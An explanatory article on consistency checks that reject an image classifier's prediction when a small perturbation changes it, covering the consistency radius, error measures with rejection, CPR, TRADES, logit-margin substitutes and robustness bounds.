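# Consistency checks against adversarial inputs: comparing a prediction with its perturbed neighbours, and choosing the radius

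## What does a consistency check compare, and what is the consistency radius?

A consistency check is a defence for machine-learning classifiers. It moves the input slightly and compares the classifier's prediction on the moved input with its prediction on the original. The system returns the prediction if the two agree and gives no answer if they differ. The consistency radius is the maximum distance the check may move the input. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier err, and most of the work on it concerns images.

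### Classifiers, boundaries and small changes

A classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes. Each image in CIFAR-10, a common test set, has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in 3,072-dimensional space. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, describe a classifier as a decision boundary that divides this space into regions, one for each class. A consistency check examines the predictions of a classifier called the base model. On its own, the base model predicts a class for every input, however close the input is to the boundary.

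In these terms, an adversarial example is a point close to a correctly classified input but on the other side of the boundary. The best-known one is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each of its values by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the network GoogLeNet then classified it as a gibbon. They attribute the error to many tiny changes adding up. If a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results, shifting every value by ε in whichever direction raises the sum increases it by ε times n times the average size of a weight. With thousands of values, an invisible shift in each can therefore produce a large shift in the output.

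The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it, so a distance means little without its norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, or about 0.031 on pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker may therefore raise or lower each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8 steps on the original scale of 0 to 255. Changing every value by the full 8 steps gives an ℓ2 distance of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of attack-resistant and ordinary models, sets an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on the same images, which rules out that change but allows a change of 127 steps to a single value.

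### Why a second small move is informative

Many attack algorithms look for the smallest change that alters the network's label, so they tend to stop just past the decision boundary. Cao and Gong tested this on a handwritten 0 from the MNIST digit set. They made an adversarial version for each of the nine wrong labels, sampled 10,000 random points from a small cube around each version, and found that the network labelled most of those points 0.

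Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, attacked adversarial examples a second time, pushing each one away from its wrong class until the prediction changed. They tried seven attacks on three image datasets, with 1,000 examples for each pairing of attack and dataset. The new prediction was the original class in 91 to 100% of cases. The lowest rates, just over 91%, came from two attacks whose examples tend to land further beyond the decision boundary.

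None of those attacks was designed to withstand a second perturbation, so the figures apply only to an attacker who does not know about the defence. The method also assumes that every input is adversarial, so it would turn a right answer into a wrong one on a clean image near a decision boundary. A consistency check instead treats a changed prediction as a reason to withhold an answer, and does not guess the correct one.

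### The attacker's distance and the defender's distance

The consistency radius, ρ, is the furthest the defender moves the image it receives, which may already have been attacked. It is easy to confuse with the attack budget, ε, the furthest an attacker may move the clean image, which the defender never sees.

The defender's radius ρ is usually much smaller than the attacker's budget ε. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023), Chen, Raghuram and colleagues built and tested a consistency check with a radius of 0.0055 on CIFAR-10 against a budget of 8/255, or 1.4 pixel steps against 8. On MNIST they used 0.1 against 0.3. The ratio ρ/ε, written δ, is about 0.18 for CIFAR-10 and 0.33 for MNIST. (Many papers use δ for the perturbation itself.) The defender chooses only ρ. When Chen and colleagues doubled the CIFAR-10 attack budget to 16/255 and kept the radius the same, δ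 halved.

The two distances are connected by the margin, m, which is the distance from an input to the nearest point that the base model classifies differently. A check that searched perfectly would reject an input exactly when m is no larger than ρ. Suppose a clean image has a margin of 7/255 and the attacker moves it the full 8/255 straight towards the nearest boundary point. The attacked image ends up 1/255 past that point, within the defender's radius of 1.4/255, so the check rejects it. If the clean margin were 6/255, the attacked image would end up 2/255 past the boundary point, and the check might well accept a wrong answer.

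Computing the exact margin of a large network is usually infeasible. An adversarial example at distance d proves that the margin is at most d, but failing to find one within that distance does not prove that the margin is larger. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses adversarial examples to bound the margin in this way. In this literature, "margin" can also mean the logit margin, which Kalita and Singh use in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026). The logit margin is the difference between the model's two highest class scores rather than a distance between images.

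### Rejection, and three ways to count errors

Withholding an answer is called rejection, written ⊥. Chen and colleagues illustrate its drawback with a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign and then needs a person to step in. The three error measures in use differ mainly in when they count a rejection as an error.

Let f be the whole system (base model plus check), y the true class of an input x, and N(x, r) the set of all inputs within distance r of x. The strictest measure is the robust error:

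$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x,\varepsilon)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}\Big]$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼 is the average over inputs. Because of the maximum, an input counts as an error if even one perturbation within the budget causes an error. Rejection also counts as an error, since ⊥ is not y. Robust accuracy is one minus this number.

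Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a more lenient measure for systems that can reject, the robust error with detection:

$$R^{\mathrm{rej}}_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\ \vee\max_{x'\in N(x,\varepsilon)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big]$$

The sign ∨ means "or". The system must classify the clean input correctly, and it may then either classify or reject each perturbed version. Without the first condition, a system that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

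Chen and colleagues object that this makes it free to reject even the tiniest perturbation. Their example is CCAT, an earlier method that rejects inputs on which the model has low confidence. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.4, it reaches 75.50% robust accuracy with detection and rejects only 1.82% of clean images. Yet for 99.30% of the test images it rejects some perturbation no larger than 0.02. They therefore add a number α between 0 and 1 that sets how far from the clean input rejection still counts as an error:

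$$R^{\mathrm{rej}}_\varepsilon(f,\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x,\alpha\varepsilon)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}\ \vee\max_{x''\in N(x,\varepsilon)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x'')\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big]$$

This is the robust error with rejection at α, and the other two measures are its values at α = 1 and α = 0. At α = 1, the first maximum runs over the whole budget and counts both rejections and wrong answers, so the second maximum adds nothing and the result is the robust error. At α = 0, the first maximum covers only the clean input, which gives the robust error with detection. Raising α between these values can add errors but never remove them. For a base model that never rejects, all values of α give the same result.

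Five invented images, with a budget of 8/255, show how far the verdicts can differ:

| What the system does within 8/255 | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies every version correctly | correct | correct | correct |
| Never wrong; rejects some versions, the nearest at 6/255 | correct | correct | error |
| Never wrong; rejects some versions, the nearest at 2/255 | correct | error | error |
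| Accepts a wrong class at 7/255 | error | error | error |
| Rejects the clean image | error | error | error |

The same system scores 60%, 40% or 20%, and real gaps can be wider. With one of their two MNIST base models, Chen and colleagues' check kept 95.8% accuracy at α = 0 under the strongest attack they list, but 0.4% at α = 1. At α = 1, an attack succeeds if it causes a rejection, and moving an image to within 0.1 of a boundary is enough to cause one. A percentage for a consistency check is therefore hard to interpret without its α.

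### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead lowered the loss on the worst version of each training image within the budget. With θ for the weights and L for the loss, the goal is

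$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x,\varepsilon)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

In practice, adversarial training alternates between two steps. The trainer holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. This remains the standard way to get a base model that resists attack, but it is far from solving the problem. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Among ten public models that *Auto-ART* (2026) takes from a leaderboard for the 8/255 budget, the best reaches 70.69%. Even that model fails on about three images in ten, and those failures make rejection attractive.

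The search inside that procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image to find which direction of change in each pixel value raises the loss. It moves every value a small step in that direction, pulls back any value that has gone beyond the budget, and repeats. Since the result can depend on the starting point, attackers often run PGD several times from random starts. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starts on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that PGD finds roughly the worst point that any gradient-based search would find, though they acknowledge that isolated worse points may exist. A consistency check can use the same search in defence, with ρ in place of ε.

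### Why the attacker must know about the check

An attack on the base model alone is a poor test of a system that can reject inputs. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) distinguish an adversary who knows nothing about the detector from one who knows its design completely. They cite an earlier study in which Carlini and a co-author broke all ten detectors they examined by writing new loss functions for the attack. An adaptive test assumes the adversary knows the detector's design completely.

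Such an attacker tries to beat a consistency check by finding an image that the base model gets wrong and whose neighbours it gets wrong in the same way. Chen and colleagues wrote an attack that raises the probability of the wrong class both at the submitted image and at the neighbour the check would examine. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, one version of their system kept 71.1% robust accuracy with detection under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. It still kept 62.9% under the adaptive attack, so the standard test had overstated its robustness by about eight points.

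### Which neighbours a check looks at

Chen and colleagues' check looks for the worst-case neighbour, the point within the radius most likely to change the prediction. This requires a PGD search for every input.

Checking random or transformed neighbours takes less computation. Cao and Gong sample points around the input and take a majority vote, without rejecting any inputs. Kalita and Singh apply six mild operations, including a slight rotation, blur and JPEG compression, and record how often the prediction stays the same. Rotating by a fixed angle changes pixel values by different amounts in different images, so a check of this type may have no single radius. Random neighbours can also miss a decision boundary that is very close to the input. In the summing model described earlier, with weights of equal size, random shifts largely cancel out, and their typical effect is smaller than the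 worst case by a factor of √n, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

The remaining option is to prove that the prediction is the same for every neighbour within the radius. Randomized smoothing, which classifies by a vote over noisy copies of the input, can give such a guarantee with high probability. Tramèr points out that any classifier with this kind of guarantee can serve as a detector that accepts an input if the proof succeeds and rejects it otherwise. Proof methods sometimes fail on stable inputs, so the detector rejects more inputs than it needs to.

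## How does the check run on a single input, and what model does it need underneath?

Chen and colleagues call their check consistent prediction-based rejection, or CPR. It works with any base model and needs no training of its own, only a short search each time the model makes a prediction. How well the search works depends on how far ordinary images lie from the base model's decision boundary. Most lie very close to it if the network was trained in the standard way.

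### The algorithm

Let ŷ(x) be the class that the base model predicts for an image x. In the ideal form of CPR, the system g returns that class only if every point within the consistency radius has the same one:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}\hat y(x) & \text{if }\hat y(\tilde x)=\hat y(x)\text{ for every }\tilde x\in N(x,\rho)\\ \bot & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Nobody can test every point, so CPR tests one. It uses PGD to look for the point within ρ where the base model gives its original answer the lowest probability:

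1. Run the base model on the received image x and note the predicted class.
2. Starting from x, take m PGD steps of size η that lower the probability of that class, staying within ρ of x. Call the end point T(x).
3. Run the base model on T(x). Return the class if it is the same as before, and reject x if it differs.

The search tries to move the input out of the predicted class because the defender does not know the true one. If an attacker has made the model classify a panda as a gibbon, the search looks for a nearby image that the model does not classify as a gibbon.

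On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Chen and colleagues used a radius of 0.0055 and took ten steps of 0.001. A pixel value that keeps moving in one direction reaches its limit on the sixth step, which leaves four steps for adjusting the others. On MNIST they took twenty steps of 0.01. The search starts from x and involves no randomness, so the same image always gets the same verdict. An attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an image, but one who has a copy of the model can compute T(x) exactly as the defender does.

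The search can miss a decision boundary within ρ, but it cannot detect one that isn't there. PGD may not reach the point where the original class is least likely. With more than two classes, that point can also be the wrong one to test. For example, the original class might have probability 0.40 at one neighbour, against 0.30 for each of two rivals, and 0.45 at another, against 0.50 for a single rival. The search picks the first neighbour, where the prediction is unchanged, and misses the second, where it has changed.

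When the search fails, CPR therefore accepts an image it should have rejected. This does no harm if the prediction is right, as it usually is on clean images. On an attacked image, CPR may accept a wrong prediction, so attackers have a reason to look for images on which the search fails.

The search also takes computing time. A forward pass computes the model's output from an image, and a backward pass computes the gradient. CPR uses m of each, plus two forward passes for the predictions at x and T(x). That makes 22 passes with m = 10 and 42 with m = 20, whereas the base model alone uses one. Chen and colleagues list the added computation as a limitation, though they found that using more than ten steps improved the results very little.

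### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each input is a single number, and the base model predicts class A below 0 and class B above it. A clean input of class A is at −0.5, and the consistency radius is 0.2.

| Input | Range within the radius | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5, clean | −0.7 to −0.3 | A, correct |
| +0.1, attacked | −0.1 to +0.3 | rejected |
| +0.3, attacked | +0.1 to +0.5 | B, wrong |

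At +0.1 the model predicts B, so the search moves left, towards A. With a step size of 0.05, it passes through +0.05, 0 and −0.05 and stops at −0.1, the edge of the permitted range. The model predicts A there, so the system rejects the input. If the search had stopped after one step, at +0.05, the model would have predicted B again and the system would have accepted the wrong prediction.

A better search would not help at +0.3, because the model predicts B everywhere within 0.2 of that point. The attacker had to move the input by 0.8 to get there, whereas a move of just over 0.5 would have fooled the base model without the check.

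The system would reject a clean input of class A at −0.1 because the boundary at 0 is only 0.1 away, even though the base model classifies the input correctly. If most clean inputs were that close to the boundary, the check would reject most of them.

### Laidlaw and Feizi's earlier version

Laidlaw and Feizi described nearly the same check in *Playing it Safe* (2019), four years before CPR. They trained a classifier adversarially, attacked every incoming image, and withheld the answer if the attack changed the class within a fixed distance. Chen and colleagues credit the idea to them and Tramèr.

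Laidlaw and Feizi also worked out how the errors of such a system depend on the base model's margins, assuming a perfect search. They give each clean image a signed margin: its distance to the boundary if the base model classifies it correctly, and minus that distance if not. Let F(t) be the share of images whose signed margin is below t. Then

$$\text{natural error}=F(\rho),\qquad \text{adversarial error}\le F(\varepsilon-\rho)$$

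The natural error is the share of clean images that the system misclassifies or rejects. To avoid both, an image must be on the right side of the boundary and more than ρ away from it. The adversarial error is the share of images that an attacker with budget ε can turn into accepted wrong answers. An accepted wrong answer has a signed margin below −ρ. Moving an image by ε changes its signed margin by at most ε, so the clean image's signed margin must have been below ε − ρ.

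The clean input in the example has a signed margin of 0.5. With a budget of 0.6, ε − ρ is 0.4, which is below the margin, so the input is safe. With a budget of 0.8, ε − ρ rises to 0.6, which exceeds the margin, and the attack that lands at +0.3 becomes possible. A good base model therefore gives few images a signed margin below ρ or below ε − ρ. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings, ρ is about 1.4/255 and ε − ρ is about 6.6/255.

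Laidlaw and Feizi tried the check on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Their base model alone classified 77.1% of clean images correctly and had an adversarial error of 50.9%. Adding the check with a radius of 4/255 reduced the adversarial error to 29.2%, and the system classified 62.9% of clean images correctly and rejected 30.1%. With a radius of 8/255, the adversarial error was 11.7%, but the system rejected nearly half of the clean images. These adversarial errors may be too low, because they come from a 100-step PGD attack, and Chen and colleagues say their own later work was the first to evaluate such a check systematically and to propose strong adaptive attacks on it.

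Laidlaw and Feizi used the check only as a baseline. They disliked running an attack on every input and suspected that one fixed distance would not suit all parts of the input space. Their own method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), adds an "abstain" output to the network and trains it to put high probability on either the true class or "abstain" when an image has been perturbed. CARL needs a single forward pass at test time.

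On MNIST, CARL cut the baseline's adversarial error by more than half without raising the natural error. The gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller. One version classified 64.4% of clean images correctly and had an adversarial error of 28.2%, both slightly better than the baseline at 4/255. CARL's test was also harder, since its figure counts an image as an error if any of six attacks succeeded.

### Why an ordinarily trained network defeats the check

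Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the accuracy of networks on clean images and again under a ten-step PGD attack. The drop between the two figures is roughly the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that have a misclassified neighbour within the attack distance. A consistency check with that distance as its radius, and an equally good search, would reject all of them. The table gives this drop for several of their networks, in percentage points:

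| Images and distance | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1, smaller network | 39.4 | 2.1 |
| MNIST, 0.1, larger network | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet, 0.005 | 85.6 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 93.8 | 40.0 |

Restricted ImageNet is a set of photographs from some of ImageNet's classes. The distance of 0.005 on that dataset is close to CPR's radius of 0.0055 on CIFAR-10, and perturbations of that size would already make an ordinary network misclassify almost all the images it had classified correctly. The CIFAR-10 row is for the full attack budget, so it does not show how much accuracy the network would lose at CPR's radius. The ordinary network's accuracy under that attack was exactly zero, so every image it had classified correctly had a margin below 0.031.

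Shrinking the radius does not make the check effective for such a model. Suppose a typical margin is 0.004 and the defender sets ρ to 0.002, so that most clean images pass. An attacker who crosses the boundary and continues a little more than 0.002 past it has used only about 0.006 of a budget of 0.031. The theorem does not help here either, because nearly all the signed margins are below ε − ρ.

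Adversarial training makes the margins large enough for the check to be usable, but not at every radius. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network classifies about 84 of every 100 images correctly. If the radius equalled the whole attack budget, the check would reject 40 of those 84. Chen and colleagues chose a much smaller radius so that CPR would reject only about 5% of correctly classified clean images.

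### TRADES: training a model to agree with itself

Chen and colleagues tested CPR on base models trained in two ways. One was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The other was TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization), which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*.

Zhang and colleagues start by splitting a classifier's robust error into two parts:

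$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

For a model that never rejects, the natural error is the share of clean images it misclassifies. The boundary error is the share it classifies correctly even though a decision boundary lies within ε. With ρ in place of ε, the boundary error is exactly the share of clean images that the model classifies correctly but an ideal consistency check would reject.

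TRADES gives each part its own term in the training loss. With h(x) for the model's class probabilities, θ for its weights and L for a loss, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(h(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'\in N(x,\varepsilon)}L\big(h(x),h(x')\big)\Big]$$

The term L(h(x), y) rewards the right answer on the clean image. The other term penalises disagreement between the predictions for the clean image and its worst neighbour. In practice, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) explains, this disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. Because the second term does not use the label y, TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images.

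TRADES also uses PGD to search for the worst neighbour, but it adds a tiny amount of random noise to the clean image before the first step. Without the noise, the disagreement would be zero, its minimum, so the gradient would also be zero and the search would have no direction to follow. CPR can start from the clean image because it lowers the probability of a single class, and the gradient of that probability is normally not zero. The two searches are otherwise much alike, so TRADES trains the model to have very nearly the property that CPR later tests.

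The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much agreement counts relative to clean accuracy. They trained a mid-sized network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with a budget of 0.031:

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

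The boundary error is the difference between clean and robust accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by about 18. Raising it further to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range of weights.

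With a larger weight, the consistency check rejects fewer correct predictions, but the base model also makes fewer of them. The check cannot make up for that loss, because it only accepts or rejects the base model's predictions. In Chen and colleagues' tests, CPR did better with TRADES than with standard adversarial training on SVHN, and about equally well with either on CIFAR-10.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

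If the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable, every consistency check inherits it from its base model. Zhang and colleagues give a simple example of an unavoidable loss, in which a line is divided into strips of width ε that alternate between classes A and B. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no errors on clean inputs, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker with budget ε can always push an input into the next strip. The lowest possible robust error is 50%, which a classifier can achieve by always predicting A, but it then also gets half of the clean inputs wrong.

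Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that such a trade-off exists in a less contrived setting. Each input has one feature that usually matches the class and many others that are weakly related to it. In an example with invented numbers, the reliable feature is +1 for class A and −1 for class B, but is wrong 10% of the time. There are also 1,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. Any one of them is nearly useless, but their mean gives the right class about 99.9% of the time.

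An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.2 moves the averages for A to where those for B were, and accuracy based on the weak features falls to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature stays at 90% accuracy under attack, but on clean inputs it is almost ten points less accurate than one that uses the weak features.

There are two good objections to applying this result to images. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the shifted inputs are not proper adversarial examples. After the attack, a thousand features indicate B, and even a classifier that knew the exact data distribution would predict B. But in the panda photograph, the attack left the animal plainly visible.

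Yang and colleagues object that real image classes do not overlap in this way. They compared every CIFAR-10 training image with the nearest one from another class, and the closest pair differed by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, about seven times the attack budget. On SVHN the smallest difference was 0.094, three times the budget, after they set aside three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257.

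If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is provably both perfectly accurate and robust to every attack smaller than r. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. After an attack smaller than r, the image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other.

The proof shows that such a classifier exists but not how to train one. Building it requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, while training provides only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the separation on samples too. They attribute the trade-off seen in practice to current training methods, which generalise poorly. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 50 percentage points more accurate under attack on its training images than on new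 ones.

They tried to narrow that gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With TRADES at a weight of 3, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.55% to 86.43% and robust accuracy from 46.63% to 49.01%. With standard adversarial training, clean accuracy also rose, but robust accuracy fell slightly.

Later models support the view that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is not fixed, at least at the levels reached so far. The best TRADES model of 2019 had 84.92% clean and 56.43% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) lists a 2023 model with 92.44% and 67.31%. Its clean accuracy is still about three points below the 95.29% of an ordinary network that Zhang and colleagues trained, so choosing a robust base model today still means losing some accuracy, though much less than the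 2019 figures suggest.

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, studied a two-class problem and found that a classifier that can abstain still performs worse on unperturbed inputs as it becomes more robust, however the abstention region is chosen. They saw the same pattern in experiments on MNIST.

### Replacing the search with a single number

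Searching for the distance to the boundary takes a lot of computation, so Ngnawé and colleagues asked whether the logit margin could replace it. This margin is the gap between the two highest class scores, which the model already computes for every prediction. A defender would choose a threshold and treat any image with a smaller margin as too close to the boundary.

This works perfectly only if the model is margin-consistent, meaning that it puts images in the same order by logit margin as by true distance to the boundary. With d_in for the distance and d_out for the logit margin, the condition for every pair of images is

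$$d_{in}(x_1)\le d_{in}(x_2)\iff d_{out}(x_1)\le d_{out}(x_2)$$

Ngnawé and colleagues proved that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. If the two orders agree, every radius corresponds to some threshold on the logit margin. If they disagree for even one pair of images, then at any radius between the two distances, the check should reject the nearer image and accept the farther one. No threshold can do both, because the nearer image has the higher logit margin.

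Real models meet the condition only approximately. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the distance to the boundary for 10,000 test images, using an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. They compared the two orders using Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For 17 of 19 robust CIFAR-10 models, τ was between 0.68 and 0.82, and for the other two it was 0.43 and 0.28. A value of 0.75 means that about seven pairs in eight are in the same order.

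High robust accuracy does not guarantee a high τ. The model with a τ of 0.43 had a robust accuracy of 63.89%, among the best in the group. Both models with low τ came from research on enlarging margins directly during training, but two cases are too few to say whether that caused the low τ. A defender would have to measure τ on the model being defended before relying on its logit margin.

Even with a high τ, the substitute rejects some images whose neighbours all have the same class. A PGD search may miss a boundary, but it never makes this error. Ngnawé and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of the images with a boundary within 8/255. On the 17 better models, it also flagged between 13% and 33% of the images with no boundary that close. On the two weak models, it flagged more than 80% of them.

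For the weak models, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to estimate the distance from the base model's internal features, using 5,000 images whose distances they had already measured. This raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one model and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other. The false alarm rates fell to 51% and 33%, which are still high for a system that would reject the flagged images.

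A threshold on the logit margin is less reliable against an attacker. Ngnawé and colleagues measured how well ranking images by logit margin matches ranking them by distance to the decision boundary, but they used ordinary test images and left specially crafted ones to future work. The adversarial examples from their distance measurements did have low logit margins, but the attack had put those examples as close to the boundary as it could. An attacker who knows about the threshold would look for a misclassified image with a high logit margin. In Chen and colleagues' adaptive tests on CIFAR-10, rejecting on low confidence, a closely related method, led to errors on 50.0% of images, compared with 43.3% for CPR with the same kind of base model.

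Ngnawé and colleagues suggest using the logit margin to decide which images deserve a more thorough attack or a formal proof. A consistency check could likewise run the PGD search only on images with a low logit margin. This would save most of the computation on clean images far from any decision boundary, but an attacker who could raise the logit margin of a wrong answer would avoid the search.

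## Why does rejecting inputs near the boundary protect against larger attacks?

As the one-dimensional example showed, a consistency check forces an attacker to go at least ρ past the decision boundary, but it also rejects clean images within ρ of the boundary. At the best radius, a model with this check can withstand attacks almost twice as large as its margins would otherwise allow. The proofs assume an ideal check, which never misses a nearby point with a different class.

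### How far the attacker has to go

Laidlaw and Feizi's argument about signed margins also gives the attacker's distance for a single image. Suppose the base model classifies a clean image x correctly, with margin m, and the check accepts a wrong class for an attacked version at distance d. The signed margin has then fallen from m to below −ρ, and it cannot change by more than d, so

$$d\ge m+\rho$$

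An attacker with budget ε therefore cannot produce an accepted error if m + ρ is greater than ε. The system must also accept the clean image, which requires m to be greater than ρ. Both conditions hold if

$$m>\max(\rho,\ \varepsilon-\rho)$$

With an attack budget of 8/255 and no check, an image needs a margin above 8/255. A check with a radius of 2/255 lowers this threshold to 6/255, and a radius of 4/255 lowers it to 4/255. A radius of 6/255 raises it back to 6/255, because the system then rejects clean images with smaller margins. The required margin is always smallest at ρ = ε/2, where it is just over half the attack budget.

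An attacker must move the input at least m + ρ, and may have to move it further. If the region with the wrong class is narrower than 2ρ, every point in it is within ρ of an edge, so the check rejects the whole region. If the boundary is flat, an attacker who moves the input just over m + ρ will succeed.

### When some rejections count as errors

The inequality covers only α = 0, where the system may reject any attacked image. Chen and colleagues proved a bound that covers every α. With ŷ for the base model and g for the system that adds a check of radius ρ = δε,

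$$R^{\mathrm{rej}}_\varepsilon(g,\alpha)\le R_{\varepsilon'}(\hat y),\qquad \varepsilon'=\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\varepsilon,\ (1-\delta)\varepsilon\}$$

The right-hand side is the base model's ordinary robust error at budget ε′. To prove the bound, we only need to show that whenever the system errs on an image, the base model errs somewhere within ε′ of that image. The system can err in two ways.

Suppose the base model with the check fails to return the true class y at some point x′ within αε of the clean image. If the base model misclassifies x′, it errs within αε. If the base model is right at x′, the check must have rejected x′ because the base model assigns a different class to some point within δε of x′. That class is not y, so the base model errs within (α + δ)ε of the clean image.

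The system may also accept a wrong class at a point x″ within ε of x. The point z = δx + (1 − δ)x″ lies on the line between the two images. Its distance from x″ is at most δε, so the base model gives z the same wrong class. Its distance from x is at most (1 − δ)ε, so the base model errs within that distance of x.

Chen and colleagues state the theorem for two classes, but the proof works for any number. It uses only the fact that if the model makes different predictions at two points, they cannot both be the true class. If the check rejects a picture of a frog because the model predicts "cat" at one point and "dog" at another, both predictions are wrong and the argument still holds.

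Only the argument about rejections applies to CPR, because CPR's PGD search can miss a disagreement. If CPR accepts a wrong class because the search missed a disagreement, the model might still predict the true class at z, and the bound on accepted errors no longer holds.

### The best radius for each α

As δ grows, (α + δ)ε rises and (1 − δ)ε falls. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

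$$\delta=\frac{1-\alpha}{2},\qquad \varepsilon'=\frac{(1+\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{2}$$

For an attack budget of 8/255, this gives:

| α | Rejection is an error up to | Best radius ρ | Budget the base model must withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | clean image only | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| 0.25 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
| 0.5 | 4/255 | 2/255 | 6/255 |
| 1 | 8/255 | 0 | 8/255 |

At α = 1 the best radius is zero, so the defender should not use a check. The check's benefit comes entirely from perturbations that the system may reject without penalty.

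Chen and colleagues illustrate the case α = 0.5 with a base model that makes no errors on clean images and has margins of at least 3ε/4. With δ = 1/4, the system with the check correctly classifies every perturbation up to ε/2 and either rejects or correctly classifies larger ones. If all the margins are between 3ε/4 and ε, an attacker can fool the base model on every image, but the system makes no errors for any α up to 0.5.

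The effect on an individual image depends on its margin. Take a budget of 8/255, a radius of 2/255 and a flat boundary:

| Margin of a correctly classified image | Base model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/255 | attacker can cause an error | rejects the clean image |
| 2/255 to 6/255 | attacker can cause an error | attacker can cause an accepted error |
| 6/255 to 8/255 | attacker can cause an error | attacker can cause only a rejection |
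| 8/255 to 10/255 | always correct | attacker can cause only a rejection |
| Above 10/255 | always correct | always correct |

The check helps on inputs with margins between 6/255 and 8/255. On inputs with margins between 8/255 and 10/255, it cannot help and may hurt. To cause a rejection on these inputs, the attacker needs a perturbation of at least 6/255, and the rejection counts as an error only if α is at least 0.75. A base model with few margins between 6/255 and 8/255 would gain little from this check, however robust it was otherwise.

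Chen and colleagues use this accounting to derive a formula for the error of a base model with no clean errors. For α up to 1 − 2δ, the error is the share of images with a margin below (1 − δ)ε. For larger α, it is the share with a margin below (α + δ)ε. The formula is exact for flat boundaries, but the true error can be lower when the wrong class forms slivers.

A defender has to choose one radius without knowing which rejections will be harmful. At CPR's CIFAR-10 setting, where δ is about 0.18, the guarantee is the same for every α up to about 0.65 and remains better than the base model's figure until α reaches about 0.82.

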